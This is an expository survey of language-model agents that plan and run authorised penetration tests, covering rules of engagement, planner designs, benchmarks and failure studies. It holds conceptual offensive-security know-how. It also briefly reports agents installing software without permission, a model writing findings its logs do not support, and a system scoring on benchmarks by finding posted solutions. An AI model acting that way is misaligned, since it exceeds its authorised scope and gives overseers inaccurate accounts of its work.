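# Language models that plan and run penetration tests and security assessments

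## What a penetration test is and what a language model does in one

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a computer system so that its owner can find and fix the weaknesses before an attacker uses them. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as testing in which assessors "mimic real-world attacks" to get past the security features of an application, system or network. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a test to seeing a doctor for a check on blood pressure and cholesterol.

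Since 2023, researchers and companies have used language models for parts of this work. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text and can write prose, code and commands on request. With the right supporting software, a model can propose a step in a test, run it and use the result to choose the next step.

Vulnerability scans are older and cheaper than penetration tests. A scanner identifies the software on each machine and compares it with a database of known weaknesses. This is quick, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners often report weaknesses that do not exist and cannot detect when several minor flaws combine into a serious one. Scanners' risk ratings can also be wrong. For example, a scanner might mark down a file server for sending passwords unencrypted even though the server is open to the public and uses no passwords. A penetration tester exploits suspected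 weaknesses to confirm that they exist and looks for combinations that give deeper access. This makes the results more reliable, but the attacks can damage systems, a risk that experienced testers can reduce but not eliminate.

A security assessment is broader than a penetration test. It determines how well a system, procedure or person meets a set of security objectives, using interviews and reviews of policies, logs and firewall rules as well as testing. Testers, unlike attackers, have limited time, so a penetration test finds only a sample of a system's weaknesses. According to the NIST handbook, testing is also less likely than document review to expose policy and configuration faults.

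### Scope and rules of engagement

A penetration test would be a crime without the system owner's permission. The scope is the list of systems and actions that the owner has authorised. The rules of engagement are the written agreement that sets the scope, the timing, the forbidden actions and the people to call.

Scarfone and colleagues describe what belongs in these papers, which both sides sign. The plan lists, by network address, the systems that testers may touch and those they may not. A payroll database that must not go down even for an hour would be excluded. If another firm hosts part of the network, that firm usually has to consent in writing too, and testers should check before they start that the public addresses on their list belong to the client. The rules of engagement also permit actions that the organisation's own policies normally prohibit, such as launching an attack to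 take over a machine. They state when testing must stop, what happens if the testers break something or find a real intruder, and how the testers store and destroy the data they collect.

The handbook is written for human readers. Under its instructions, assessors meet the client's contact to discuss any questions about scope that come up during the work. A language model does not do this unless the software around it includes a way to ask.

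### A test of a small web shop

Sources divide a penetration test into phases differently. The NIST handbook lists planning, discovery, attack and reporting. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an early and influential testing assistant, lists reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability assessment, exploitation and post-exploitation, and includes reporting in the last phase. The invented example below shows what happens in each of NIST's four phases.

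A company of twelve people sells garden tools online. It runs the shop itself and tries out changes on a duplicate of the site filled with made-up customers. An outside firm handles the card payments. In the planning phase, the owner and a testing company agree that the duplicate is in scope and that the payment firm's systems are not, because that firm has not consented to testing. They also agree that testing will take place on three evenings, that nobody may delete an order, and that the owner will be reachable by phone throughout. The scanner is not used until later, when it receives the list of addresses. The human tester asks awkward questions, such as who owns the mail server, and signs the agreement. A model can draft the agreement or turn it into a checklist, but only the owner can authorize an attack on the shop.

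Discovery comes next. The scanner lists the services that respond and returns nine possible weaknesses, most of them old software versions. The human tester opens two test accounts, buys a spade with each, and notices that every order produces an invoice page. A model can read both the scanner's output and the shop's pages, merge the duplicates and list things worth checking. If it has a tool for visiting web pages, it can also open accounts and place orders as she did.

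In the attack phase, the tester checks whether the shop verifies who is requesting an invoice. She logs in as one test customer and requests the other's invoice, and the shop shows it. This proves the flaw, so she stops there. The scanner missed it because the page runs as its programmer wrote it and matches no entry in a database of known flaws. A language model could also identify this possible flaw and run the same test. One of the scanner's nine warnings turns out to be false because the hosting company had installed the fix without changing the version number.

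The invoice also contains the address of a staff login page that nobody had listed, so the tester returns to discovery. Scarfone and colleagues include this loop in their diagram of the phases. The staff page belongs to the duplicate site, so she examines it and finds nothing. A second link leads to the payment firm, which she recognises from the exclusion list and leaves alone. A model would need that list in its input, or software that blocks the request.

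Testers prepare for the report throughout the test by keeping logs. At the end, the scanner prints its nine warnings with its own ratings. The human tester reports one serious flaw, explains that on the live shop it would expose customers' names and addresses, recommends a repair, and adds that the company has no routine for reviewing new pages. A model can write such a report from the logs in minutes. It can also write a convincing account of a weakness that the logs don't support, so a person or a program has to check each finding against the evidence. After the company repairs the page, the tester repeats her check.

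### The loop of a testing agent

A testing agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run tools, read their output and choose the next step. This software is called the harness, and it includes instructions, memory, tool connections and checks. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) divide such a system into a planner, an executor and a perceptor.

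The planner starts from the goal, the scope and the information gathered about the target so far. It works out which actions are possible, picks the most valuable one and passes it to the executor as a single step, such as checking whether one test customer can open another's invoice. The executor turns that step into an exact command and runs it against the shop. The output may be a web page, an error message or several thousand lines from a scanner. The perceptor reduces this to something the planner can use, such as a note that the invoice page does not check ownership. The planner adds the note to its record of the target and chooses the next step. The loop runs until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or has nothing left to try.

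One model can fill all three roles, and some systems leave a role out. If the planner is a language model, the harness can give it raw tool output directly, without a separate perceptor. CAI, an open-source system in Wang and colleagues' comparison of ten designs, works this way. In CheckMate, which Wang and colleagues built, the planner is instead a conventional planning program that tracks which actions are possible, and language models carry out the actions and interpret the results. Distinguishing the roles helps in tracing errors, because a planner that reasons well will still go wrong if the perceptor wrongly reports that a login succeeded.

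A run's trajectory is the full record of its decisions, tool calls and outputs. When one agent calls another as a tool, however, the definition used in *PentestJudge* (2025), a study of how to grade testing agents, includes only the second agent's final answer. Someone auditing the run therefore can't see from the trajectory what the second agent did to the target.

An assistant proposes steps to a human, who acts as the executor, while an agent executes the steps itself. The same model can fill either role. With an assistant, a person sees each command before it reaches the target and can correct a bad one. This is a safeguard, but it makes assistants harder to evaluate. Wang and colleagues point out that studies cannot easily standardise how much the human helps, so part of an assistant's score may be due to the operator.

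*AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) compared the two arrangements directly, using OpenAI's GPT-4o on three practice machines. The agent and a person using the ordinary chat window each completed 15 to 25 per cent of the subtasks, with the agent slightly ahead. The agent's runs cost $96.20 in total, against $20 for a month's chat subscription. Letting GPT-4o run commands itself improved its results only slightly, though the test covered just three machines and the model is now several generations old.

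### From attack graphs to autonomous agents

Attempts to automate penetration testing are older than language models. One approach draws an attack graph, a map of the positions an intruder could reach and the steps that connect them, and searches it for a path to the goal. This works if the program knows the whole network and every step behaves as expected, but a tester starting a job does not know the whole network and cannot be sure that each step will work. Other researchers treated the test as a decision under uncertainty. Their programs assign probabilities to what is on the network, choose between looking further and attacking, and revise the probabilities after each result. A related method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a strategy by trial and reward. According to Wang and colleagues, the calculations in the probabilistic approach become unmanageable as networks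 grow, and nobody has good real-world figures for inputs such as the chance that a given exploit succeeds. The older planners also could not read an unfamiliar web page.

In 2023, Deng and colleagues measured how much of a penetration test language models could do. They took 13 practice machines, split the work of breaking into them into 182 subtasks, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard suggest each move, which the researchers then typed in. The models were good at individual steps, such as operating a tool or interpreting its output, but poor at keeping track of the whole test. They forgot earlier discoveries and fixated on whatever they had done last, leaving other openings unexplored.

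PentestGPT responded to that weakness by dividing the work among three modules. One acts as the lead tester and tracks the whole test as a tree of tasks. Another acts as a junior tester and works out the detailed commands for one task at a time. The third condenses tool output and web pages. This split let GPT-4 complete 58.6 per cent more subtasks than it did alone. The code gathered more than 6,200 stars on the software-sharing site GitHub within nine months, and later systems borrowed the task tree. Although the paper calls the system automated, a person still ran the commands.

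*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) covers the work that followed. It collects 81 papers: 2 from 2023, 13 from 2024, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Of these, 36 are about general-purpose testing systems, 19 are about benchmarks and only 2 are about defence. The survey sorts the designs into four phases, each a response to the obstacle that stopped the one before.

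| Phase | What the design does | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only reasoning (2023) | The model plans from written descriptions and a person runs every command | The model cannot act by itself |
| Single agents with tools (2023–2024) | The model operates scanners, exploit software and a command line directly | In long tests the text piles up and reasoning gets worse |
| Several agents together (2024–2025) | Specialised agents divide up planning, information gathering and attack | The agents learn from human demonstrations and stay within known techniques |
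| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (2025–2026) | Training rewards results that software can check, such as gaining administrator rights | Successes are rare in training, and resetting the target each time is expensive |

The survey's four phases simplify the history. Its catalogue lists PentestGPT as a tool-using system, but its text uses PentestGPT as the main example of the text-only phase. A more serious problem is that the survey attributes progress to system design, when the underlying models were also improving. When Wang and colleagues tested existing systems in 2025, the best was Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, running Sonnet 4.5 with no adaptation for security work. It beat every purpose-built predecessor by a wide margin, although CheckMate then did better. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) points out that papers presenting a new design often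 also change the model, the tools or the spending limit, so a higher score could come from any of these changes.

### The practice targets

Most published results come from practice targets, since few owners will allow an experimental agent on a working network. The most common kind is the capture-the-flag task, a challenge with a planted weakness and a hidden string of characters, the flag, that proves somebody exploited it. Software can check the flag instantly, which makes these tasks convenient for scoring and training agents. Scoring is usually all or nothing, so an agent that completes every step except the last gets zero. He et al. add that such tasks typically present one target, already identified, with no active defences. Unlike the web shop test, these tasks have no exclusion list or final report.

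The set of 104 web challenges known as XBOW is named after a company that sells automated penetration testing. According to the company's founder, de Moor (2024), in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, the company had several penetration testing firms write the challenges so that it could compare its technology with human professionals. In November 2024, *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) announced their public release. A score "on XBOW" is an agent's result on these challenges and need not involve the company's product.

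Each XBOW task is a small, isolated web application, and the set covers 26 categories of weakness. In the experiments of *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), the agent received only the application's web address. XBOW publishes no official solutions, to keep them out of the training data of new models. *Mako* (2026), which presents an agent for attacking web applications, also plants a new random flag before every run so that a memorised flag won't work. The set labels 45 tasks easy, 51 medium and 8 hard. These labels are a doubtful guide to how difficult a task is for an agent. Mako's median solution took 7.5 turns on the easy tasks and 2 on the hard ones, though eight hard tasks are too few to prove much.

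Scores on the set are not always comparable, because some studies use only part of it. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* uses 30 tasks. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) uses 22 and leaves out challenges that its researchers considered mere puzzles. *Baselines Before Architecture* cautions that even the full set cannot stand in for a real test, where finding the targets, agreeing on the scope and coping with defenders can matter as much as breaking in.

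GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, comes closer to an office network. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage accounts and permissions across their Windows computers. OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory* lists the full version of GOAD as five virtual machines in three domains, which are groups of computers and accounts under common administration. There are also versions with two and three machines, so results on GOAD need to be reported with the version used. A tester at the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, who goes by the name Mayfly, built it. In an interview for Help Net Security's *GOAD*, Mayfly said the firm needed somewhere to try out a newly disclosed Windows flaw and to train new staff for tests inside clients' networks. On GOAD, an agent can use what it learns on one machine to reach the next, which it can't do on a single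 isolated web application.

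## How the model writes and revises the test plan

The plan for a penetration test changes with almost every result, and a testing agent has to store the current version somewhere. Some agents leave it in the running text that the model reads, some have the model keep a list or a tree, and some use ordinary software to maintain it.

### Lists and fixed stages

The simplest agents have no separate plan. The model reads a record of everything so far and picks one action, and the harness adds the result to the end of the record. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* points out that this growing record serves as the plan. That is enough for a short job, but in a long one, the note that two test customers exist may be thousands of lines back by the time the model needs it.

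Other systems fix the order of work in advance. PentestAgent, a 2024 design, goes through intelligence gathering, vulnerability analysis and exploitation, and stores each stage's results for the next. In the shop, the first stage would list the pages, the second would pick out the invoice page and the third would test it. The agent cannot return to an earlier stage, so when the test exposes the staff login page, it cannot go back to look at that page. If the first stage misses the invoice page, no later stage corrects the mistake.

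A test plan also depends on what the model knew when it wrote it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* analyzed 660 logs from 15 systems and found that one, newmapta, sometimes asked the model for a plan before gathering much information. The model then produced general headings such as "vulnerability identification", which the designers could have put in the prompt. Another system, CHYing, gathered information first, but with a fixed script that did not look for unlisted pages, so its plans focused on the address it started from.

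A state machine lets the agent return to some earlier steps. Its designers define a small set of states and the rules for moving between them. AutoPT, a 2024 system for testing web applications, has five states: scanning, selecting, reconnaissance, exploitation and checking. The software stores the current state, and the result of each step determines the next one. If the first of the shop's nine scanner warnings proved false, the agent would go back to selecting and take another. But it can only make moves that the designers foresaw. The state also doesn't record how promising the current attempt is, so an agent can keep trying to exploit something long after a person would have given up.

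### Trees and graphs

A task tree, which PentestGPT introduced in 2023, lets the model keep several lines of work open at once. The target is at the root, with areas of work below it and single tasks below those. Each task has a label such as completed, pending or failed. For the shop, one branch might cover customer accounts, including the invoice check, and another the hosting software, including the nine warnings. After each result, the model updates the task's label, adds any new tasks and chooses where to go next. If a warning proves false, the model marks that task as failed and moves to a neighbouring one while keeping the rest of the tree.

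*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a system of only 630 lines of code that works this way. Its planner keeps the tree as a text list and starts a new executor for each task. The executor runs commands until it judges the task finished or reaches a limit, then returns a summary. The harness then deletes the executor, so any confusion in its context does not carry over to the next one, but the planner has only the summaries and a shared store of findings to work from.

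Trees work badly when one branch needs something from another. A task in one branch may need the two customer accounts that an agent opened while exploring the shop in another, but the tree has no way to show that dependency. Trees are also poor at representing parallel tasks and returns to earlier steps, according to He and colleagues. When the tree is plain text, the model also has to reproduce it correctly at every revision, and the tree grows as the test goes on.

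In a graph, a task can have more than one parent. VulnBot, a 2025 system, stores each task along with the tasks it depends on. For example, comparing the two customers' invoices would depend on opening both accounts and placing an order with each. The software can use these dependencies to identify which tasks are ready and which could run at the same time. When a task fails, the model adds new tasks or changes the ones that depended on it.

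*Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Intentest, which puts facts in the graph instead of tasks. Each point is a fact the agent has verified, and each arrow is an intention that starts from the facts that justify it. The model can suggest any next move, but the software rejects suggestions that are not based on recorded facts. To examine the shop's staff login page, for example, the agent would have to start from the recorded fact that an invoice contains the page's address. The weak point is the check before a fact enters the graph. Intentest never alters a stored fact, so if the agent misreads a page and records that the shop verifies who is requesting an invoice, the error stays and the real flaw may go untested.

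A result improves the plan only if the right information gets back to the planner. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes several systems where this went wrong. In one, the executor reported so little about its failures that the planner kept issuing nearly the same task. CHYing's planner usually offered two options with a confidence rating for each, and the agent in charge often took the higher-rated one and left the other unexplored. Cruiser's reviewing component wrote out the next four steps every time, but the executor typically used only the first, and the unused steps piled up in the text.

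Failures are also ambiguous. If the shop refuses a request, the page may be secure or the agent may have logged in incorrectly. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate reviewer model that diagnoses each failure before the planner decides whether to repair the task or leave it. The system also stores clues separately from tasks, so a clue found on one branch can help on another.

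### A general coding agent against specialised systems

All these designs assume that a language model needs help with planning. In December 2025 Wang and colleagues compared several of them with agents that had no such help. They drew 120 targets at random from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable applications, and disguised the targets so that a model would not recognise them. They ran four specialised systems (PentestGPT, PentestAgent, CAI and AutoPentester) and three general coding agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, and Google's Gemini Code Assist with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every system received the same task description and could use a standard set of security tools. When a specialised system needed a human operator, the researchers ran its commands and reported the output but gave no advice.

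Earlier studies had counted subtasks, which an agent can complete without learning anything useful, for example by exploring a website and discovering nothing. Wang and colleagues instead checked each run by hand against eleven milestones. These include mapping the services on the target (the first), finding a weakness an attacker could use (the third), obtaining a way to exploit it (the fourth) and opening an interactive session on the machine (the seventh). Later milestones include gaining administrator rights and moving to another machine.

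Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 led at almost every milestone and remained strong through the seventh. PentestGPT's results dropped after the first milestone because nobody was guiding it. PentestAgent, which searches the web for known exploits, did better than CAI and the other two coding agents but made no progress beyond the fourth. Codex and Gemini Code Assist often paused to ask for decisions, despite an instruction not to. The results for the last four milestones are hard to interpret because each Vulhub target is a single application and may not let an agent reach them.

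The systems in the comparison ran on different models, with each specialised system using the strongest one it supported, so Claude Code's lead may partly reflect the quality of Sonnet 4.5. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, Wang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 in a different harness, OpenInterpreter, and o4-mini in Claude Code. Neither combination reached the third milestone on any task. Claude Code's success therefore depended on both a strong model and a good harness, but not on a special planner for security work.

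Claude Code still planned badly over long runs. For no clear reason, it scanned the whole target in one session and only a shortlist of its own in another. It also abandoned work halfway. After finding a promising exploit, it might switch to a different target and later repeat what it had already done. In the shop, this would be like opening one test account, switching to the hosting software, and never opening the second account that the invoice check needs.

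Two other weaknesses made this worse. Claude Code often skipped the investigation needed to find out which attack fitted the target, and it missed cues that an experienced tester would notice, such as a URL pattern that reveals which publishing software a site runs. It also tended to write its own scripts when established security tools would have tested more in less time. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because such tools appear too rarely in the training data.

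### A planning program that chooses the next action

Wang and colleagues designed CheckMate to avoid these weaknesses. It uses a classical planner, a conventional planning program that searches over a set of declared actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are true afterwards. In the shop, comparing invoice access would require that two test customers exist, that each has placed an order and that the agent knows where the invoice page is. The effect of opening an account is that another customer exists. From this, the planner can work out that the agent needs a second account before it can make the comparison, and it will not drop that step from the plan.

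Traditional planners need to know the effect of every action beforehand. A tester can't know in advance whether the shop will show one customer another's invoice, so CheckMate allows actions with unknown effects. CheckMate starts with the facts it has and looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. If it finds one, it runs the sequence. Otherwise, it lists the actions that are possible now, and the model picks one. A coding agent then carries out that action using a short prompt written for the action, and the planner fills in details such as the target's address.

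Next, the system turns the output into new facts. It uses fixed rules when the output has a regular format and a model when the output is free text, such as an error message. The new facts make further actions possible, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or has tried everything on the list.

On the 120 Vulhub targets, 88 per cent of CheckMate's attempts reached an interactive session. Wang and colleagues report success rates more than 20 per cent higher than Claude Code's. On 20 tasks that both could solve, CheckMate cost an average of $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes, respectively 53 and 54 per cent less than Claude Code. When each task was run three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded in all three runs on 75 per cent of the tasks.

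One target, an old version of a messaging program, shows where the savings came from. CheckMate needed three steps. It scanned the target, confirmed the program's exact version and used a matching exploit. Claude Code took 26 steps. It abandoned its first scans because of a missing permission that it could have supplied, wrote its own scanner, searched in gradually wider ranges and repeatedly switched between lines of attack. It never connected the version number to the most suitable exploit.

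Not all of this improvement is due to planning. CheckMate's declared actions include ready-made modules for published flaws, and Vulhub consists largely of applications with published flaws, so the benchmark suits CheckMate. Wang and colleagues therefore tried giving Claude Code a searchable database of more than 14,000 such modules. In another version, they had it keep its plan in a structured file and update it after each command. On each of 20 tasks, every version got into the target at least once. Both additions could make Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate was still the cheapest, fastest and most consistent. On these tasks, the planner saved money and made success more consistent, but it did not get into any target that Claude Code could not.

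A classical planner can use only the actions on its list. The shop's own programmer wrote the code behind its invoice page, so no module for a published flaw applies there. The planner can include a comparison of what two customers can see only if somebody has declared a general action for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues expect such planners to get stuck on unusual web applications for much the same reason, although they did not test this with CheckMate.

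### Why runs fail

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, studied failures more closely. From 28 candidate systems, they selected the 10 that had a language model at the core, focused on penetration testing or capture-the-flag tasks, and had published technical details. They then ran five of these (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and an earlier version of Cochise) on the 104 XBOW tasks, the 13 practice machines from the original PentestGPT study and the five machines of GOAD. They tested each system with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept the best of three attempts.

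The five systems solved between 27 and 39 per cent of the XBOW tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40 and 49 per cent with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that many designs made up for temporary weaknesses in the models, and so mattered less as the models improved. For example, summaries helped when models could read only a little text at once, and dividing the work among several agents helped when models followed complicated instructions poorly.

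The evidence that the designs are converging is weaker than this suggests. The gap on XBOW shrank only from 12 points to 9. On the 13 machines, the paper describes a gap of one machine with GPT-5, but its results table shows VulnBot compromising eight and Cochise four. In a later round using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, four of the systems scored between 50 and 61 per cent on XBOW, a gap of 11 points. The effect of the model is much clearer, as the weakest system with GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the strongest with GPT-4o, a model 15 months older.

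Two researchers independently classified the causes of 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, and then settled their disagreements. They attributed 42 per cent to capability gaps. In these runs the agent often chose the right approach but lacked the right tool, used a tool wrongly or misread its output. For instance, an agent might plan to compare two customers' invoices but be unable to operate the login page. In the other 58 per cent, the agent had already shown it could use its tools but planned badly or lost track of the test.

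| Planning or state failure | Share of the 200 failed runs | What it would look like in the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting earlier discoveries | 18% | The agent opens two accounts and later cannot log in because it has lost the passwords |
| Committing too early | 16% | It keeps working on the first scanner warning and never looks at the invoice page |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% | It lists every page in the shop and never tests one |
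| Failing to link steps | 12% | It finds the staff page's address in an invoice but does not use it |

The mix of failures depends on the length of the task. XBOW tasks usually take one to three steps, and better tools would resolve 68 per cent of the failures there. An attack on GOAD requires five to ten chained steps, and 79 per cent of failures would persist regardless of the tools. Deng and colleagues tested the XBOW finding by giving PentestGPT the tool instructions it lacked, which raised its XBOW score from 27 to 38 per cent.

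### Estimating how hard a path is

Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to a single cause: the agents cannot tell whether a line of attack will take three more steps or thirty. Their new system, PentestGPT v2, estimates this as it works. The estimate draws on four things:

- how many steps seem to remain
- how strong the evidence for the path is
- how much of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is already full
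- how often earlier attempts on the same path have succeeded

The model predicts the exact number of steps poorly. In a small trial, it was off by about four steps on average, but it usually ranked paths correctly by length, so the system uses only the ranking.

Ordinary software stores the tree of possible attacks and applies the estimate of how hard each path is. The agent gathers more information when a path looks hard and attacks when it looks easy. When the estimate falls in between, the model decides what to do. The software drops a path that still looks hard after several attempts, but reconsiders it if the agent later finds login details that might help. In the shop, repeated failures on one scanner warning would make the agent look elsewhere, and it might then reach the invoice page.

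The paper's introduction reports that adding the difficulty estimate cut planning failures from 58 to 27 per cent and left capability failures unchanged. It gives no table or description of the experiment behind these numbers. The percentages cannot be shares of the failures that remained, because the capability share would then have risen as the planning share fell. If they are percentages of the original number of failures, about three in ten failures disappeared. That would be a useful improvement, but readers cannot rely on the claim without a published experiment.

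The overall results are better documented. In the best of three runs on XBOW, PentestGPT v2 solved 91 per cent of tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and 85 per cent with GPT-5.2. The averages were 89 and 83 per cent. The best older system reached 61 per cent. PentestGPT v2 also took full control of 12 of the 13 practice machines, against 9 for the best older system, and 4 of GOAD's 5 machines, against 2.

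Only part of this gain comes from planning, because the older systems kept their original tools. Deng and colleagues measured the contributions by adding one component at a time, using GPT-5.2:

| Version of the system | XBOW tasks solved | GOAD machines taken (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a command line only | 54% | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates and tree search | 77% | 3 |
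| With separate memory | 85% | 4 |

Better tools account for the largest share of the improvement on XBOW and none of it on GOAD, which fits the analysis of failures. The starting point, a model with a command line and no special design, scored 54 per cent, within the range of scores for the four older systems on the same model.

The new planner changed how the agent searched. On the 13 machines, PentestGPT v2 explored an average of 7.8 branches, against 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and changed direction after about 5 steps instead of 12. On one machine, the original was still trying to crack a password after 47 failures. PentestGPT v2 tried another way in after its early failures and succeeded.

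An agent that gives up early can abandon a path that would have worked. The one machine that PentestGPT v2 could not compromise runs a game service with an undocumented protocol. The agent identified the service correctly but dropped the path after three failures. Dead ends and unfamiliar paths both produce repeated failures and weak evidence, so the agent cannot use its estimate to tell them apart.

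Deng and colleagues also entered the system, using Claude Opus 4.1, in a live competition on the training site Hack The Box between May and August 2025. It solved 10 of 13 new machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. The three it missed were all in the two hardest categories. Li and colleagues dispute the published scores. PentestGPT v2 runs on top of Claude Code, which can search the web, and they say the system found solutions posted by other people. They also say Deng and colleagues considered only when official solutions came out.

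### Whether strong models still need a special planner

The fairest test runs the same model in a plain coding agent and in a system with its own planner. *Baselines Before Architecture* makes two such comparisons, measuring an unmodified Codex against the published XBOW scores of PentestGPT v2 and of MAPTA, a 2025 system that divides the work among coordinating, executing and validating agents. The other plain agent in the table below is Claude Code.

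| System with its own planner | Model, and its age in December 2026 | Measure | Plain agent | Special system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5, 16 months | XBOW tasks solved | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2, 12 months | XBOW tasks solved, average | 79.8% | 83% |
| CheckMate | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 months | Vulhub tasks solved in all three attempts | 75% | 100% |
| PentestGPT v2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 months | Subtasks on ten new machines | 34.2% | 36.2% |
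| MazeRunner | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 months | Subtasks on ten new machines | 34.2% | 47.7% |
| Intentest | DeepSeek V4 Pro, under a year | Capture-the-flag tasks solved | 41.2% | 88.2% |

On XBOW, a specialised planner now adds little. PentestGPT v2 averaged about three points more than plain Codex, which has no security planner, running GPT-5.2. With the newer GPT-5.5, plain Codex averaged 92.3 per cent, which is higher than PentestGPT v2. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt lowered its score. The study did not rerun either specialised system and had to repair about 40 of the tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. The difference with GPT-5 is larger and harder to dismiss. Plain Codex averaged 67.3 per cent, while none of the five specialised systems that Deng and colleagues tested reached 50, so some specialised designs may have made the model perform worse.

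The form of the plan also predicts results poorly. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* ran 13 specialised systems and two plain coding agents on DeepSeek V3.2, a model now about a year old. Each attempted 22 XBOW tasks twice, for a maximum of 130 points. The winner, with 88 points, used a simple linear plan but had several agents try different ideas at once. Of the two systems that planned with graphs, one scored 83 and the other, VulnBot, scored 27. PentestGPT, which planned with a tree, scored 18. The two coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, scored 69 and 72 with only short prompts, ahead of nine of the specialised systems.

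He et al. conclude that explicit plans consistently reduce invented actions and help agents finish more tasks. They compare explicit planning with unguided prompting, a weaker baseline than a modern coding agent such as Claude Code, which already keeps a to-do list and detects when a command has stalled.

The evidence for a special planner is stronger on longer tests. Li and colleagues tested systems on ten Hack The Box machines from February to April 2026, banned published solutions and gave every system the same budget. MazeRunner gained at least ordinary user access to six machines, while plain Claude Code and PentestGPT v2 each did so on two. PentestGPT v2's difficulty estimates made almost no difference, but MazeRunner's combination of reviewer and stored clues appears to have helped. However, ten machines is a small sample, and Li and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on CheckMate,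 were testing their own system.

In their trial runs, plain Claude Code broke into every Vulhub and XBOW target they tried, and the models readily recognised these targets and recalled the solutions. Tests on these older targets therefore measure memory more than planning. Wang and colleagues disguised their Vulhub targets, but a model may still recognise a well-known application from its own pages.

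Intentest shows the largest gap, mainly because of the harder tasks. Claude Code solved 82 per cent of the easy tasks and none of the 12 hard ones, while Intentest solved all the easy tasks and 75 per cent of the hard ones. But Claude Code was at a disadvantage because it ran on a DeepSeek model instead of one of Anthropic's, and its prompt allowed it to give up. On hard tasks it stopped after an average of about 20 of the 40 permitted rounds.

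Wang, Zhang and colleagues credit the graph of facts for Intentest's success, but they never tested the system without it. They switched off only the component that recommends the next move. Intentest then solved the same tasks but took an average of 11 rounds per success instead of 7. Their evidence for the graph is the comparison with VulnBot, which differs from Intentest in many other ways.

A simple planner can be enough when the model is strong. Cochise, which uses a plain text tree, took control of all three GOAD domains in three of five runs with Claude Opus 4.7, and did equally well with Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In Deng and colleagues' tests, an earlier version of Cochise took only two of GOAD's five machines with Gemini 3 Flash, so a newer model cannot fully explain the improvement. Happe and Cito did not run the same two models without a planner. In their pilot runs, a minimal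 programming agent gained initial access to GOAD but got no further, which they treat as an observation about one pairing of agent and model.

Happe and Cito expect agents to need less of this supporting structure as models improve. They would still keep a planner, because smaller models, which an organisation might prefer for privacy or cost, benefit from explicit structure. A planner also gives each piece of work a stated goal, so a researcher reading the log can see what each command was for and how much of the budget went on changing the plan.

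## How the plan becomes tool runs and what the system remembers

A planner's next step is usually a short statement of intent, such as "check which services are open on the shop's server". This becomes an exact command in one of three ways: a person types it, the model writes it into a command line itself, or the model fills in a form that software checks and turns into a command.

### Typing, writing and filling in forms

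With an assistant such as the original PentestGPT, a person types the commands and can correct a wrong address or a misspelt option, but may also fill gaps in the model's advice without noticing. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested PentestGPT on simulated office networks by entering the commands it recommended. After finding a web server, PentestGPT advised looking for vulnerabilities but did not explain how, which an experienced tester would have known. It never got beyond six commands before it stopped.

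Systems vary widely in how much human help they need. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) counted how often people had to step in during tests of several systems. On Active Directory tasks, people intervened 20 times for AutoAttacker and twice for PenHeal.

A model with access to a shell, the text window for typing commands to an operating system, writes each command in full. It can use any installed program, write a short script when no program fits, and see the exact output. But nothing checks the command before it runs. A mistyped option can make a scan fail, and a wrong digit in its target address can send it to somebody else's server.

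Many programs stop to ask the user a question. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes a run in which VulnBot called a program it had failed to install. The operating system offered to install it and waited for a yes or no, and the run got stuck. Most of the systems in the study only read what a program prints and cannot detect that it is waiting for an answer. VulnBot and PentestGPT also installed software packages without permission, which could bring malicious code into a test.

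In function calling, the model fills in a form, and software uses it to build and run the command. The form for a service scan might have one field for the address and another for how thorough the scan should be. The software rejects the form if a field is empty or contains the wrong type of value. Forms prevent most spelling errors, and they let a mediator, the software that allows or refuses each action, read the address from its field and compare it with the scope. Designers can also give each agent only the forms it needs, so that an agent gathering information has no access to attack tools.

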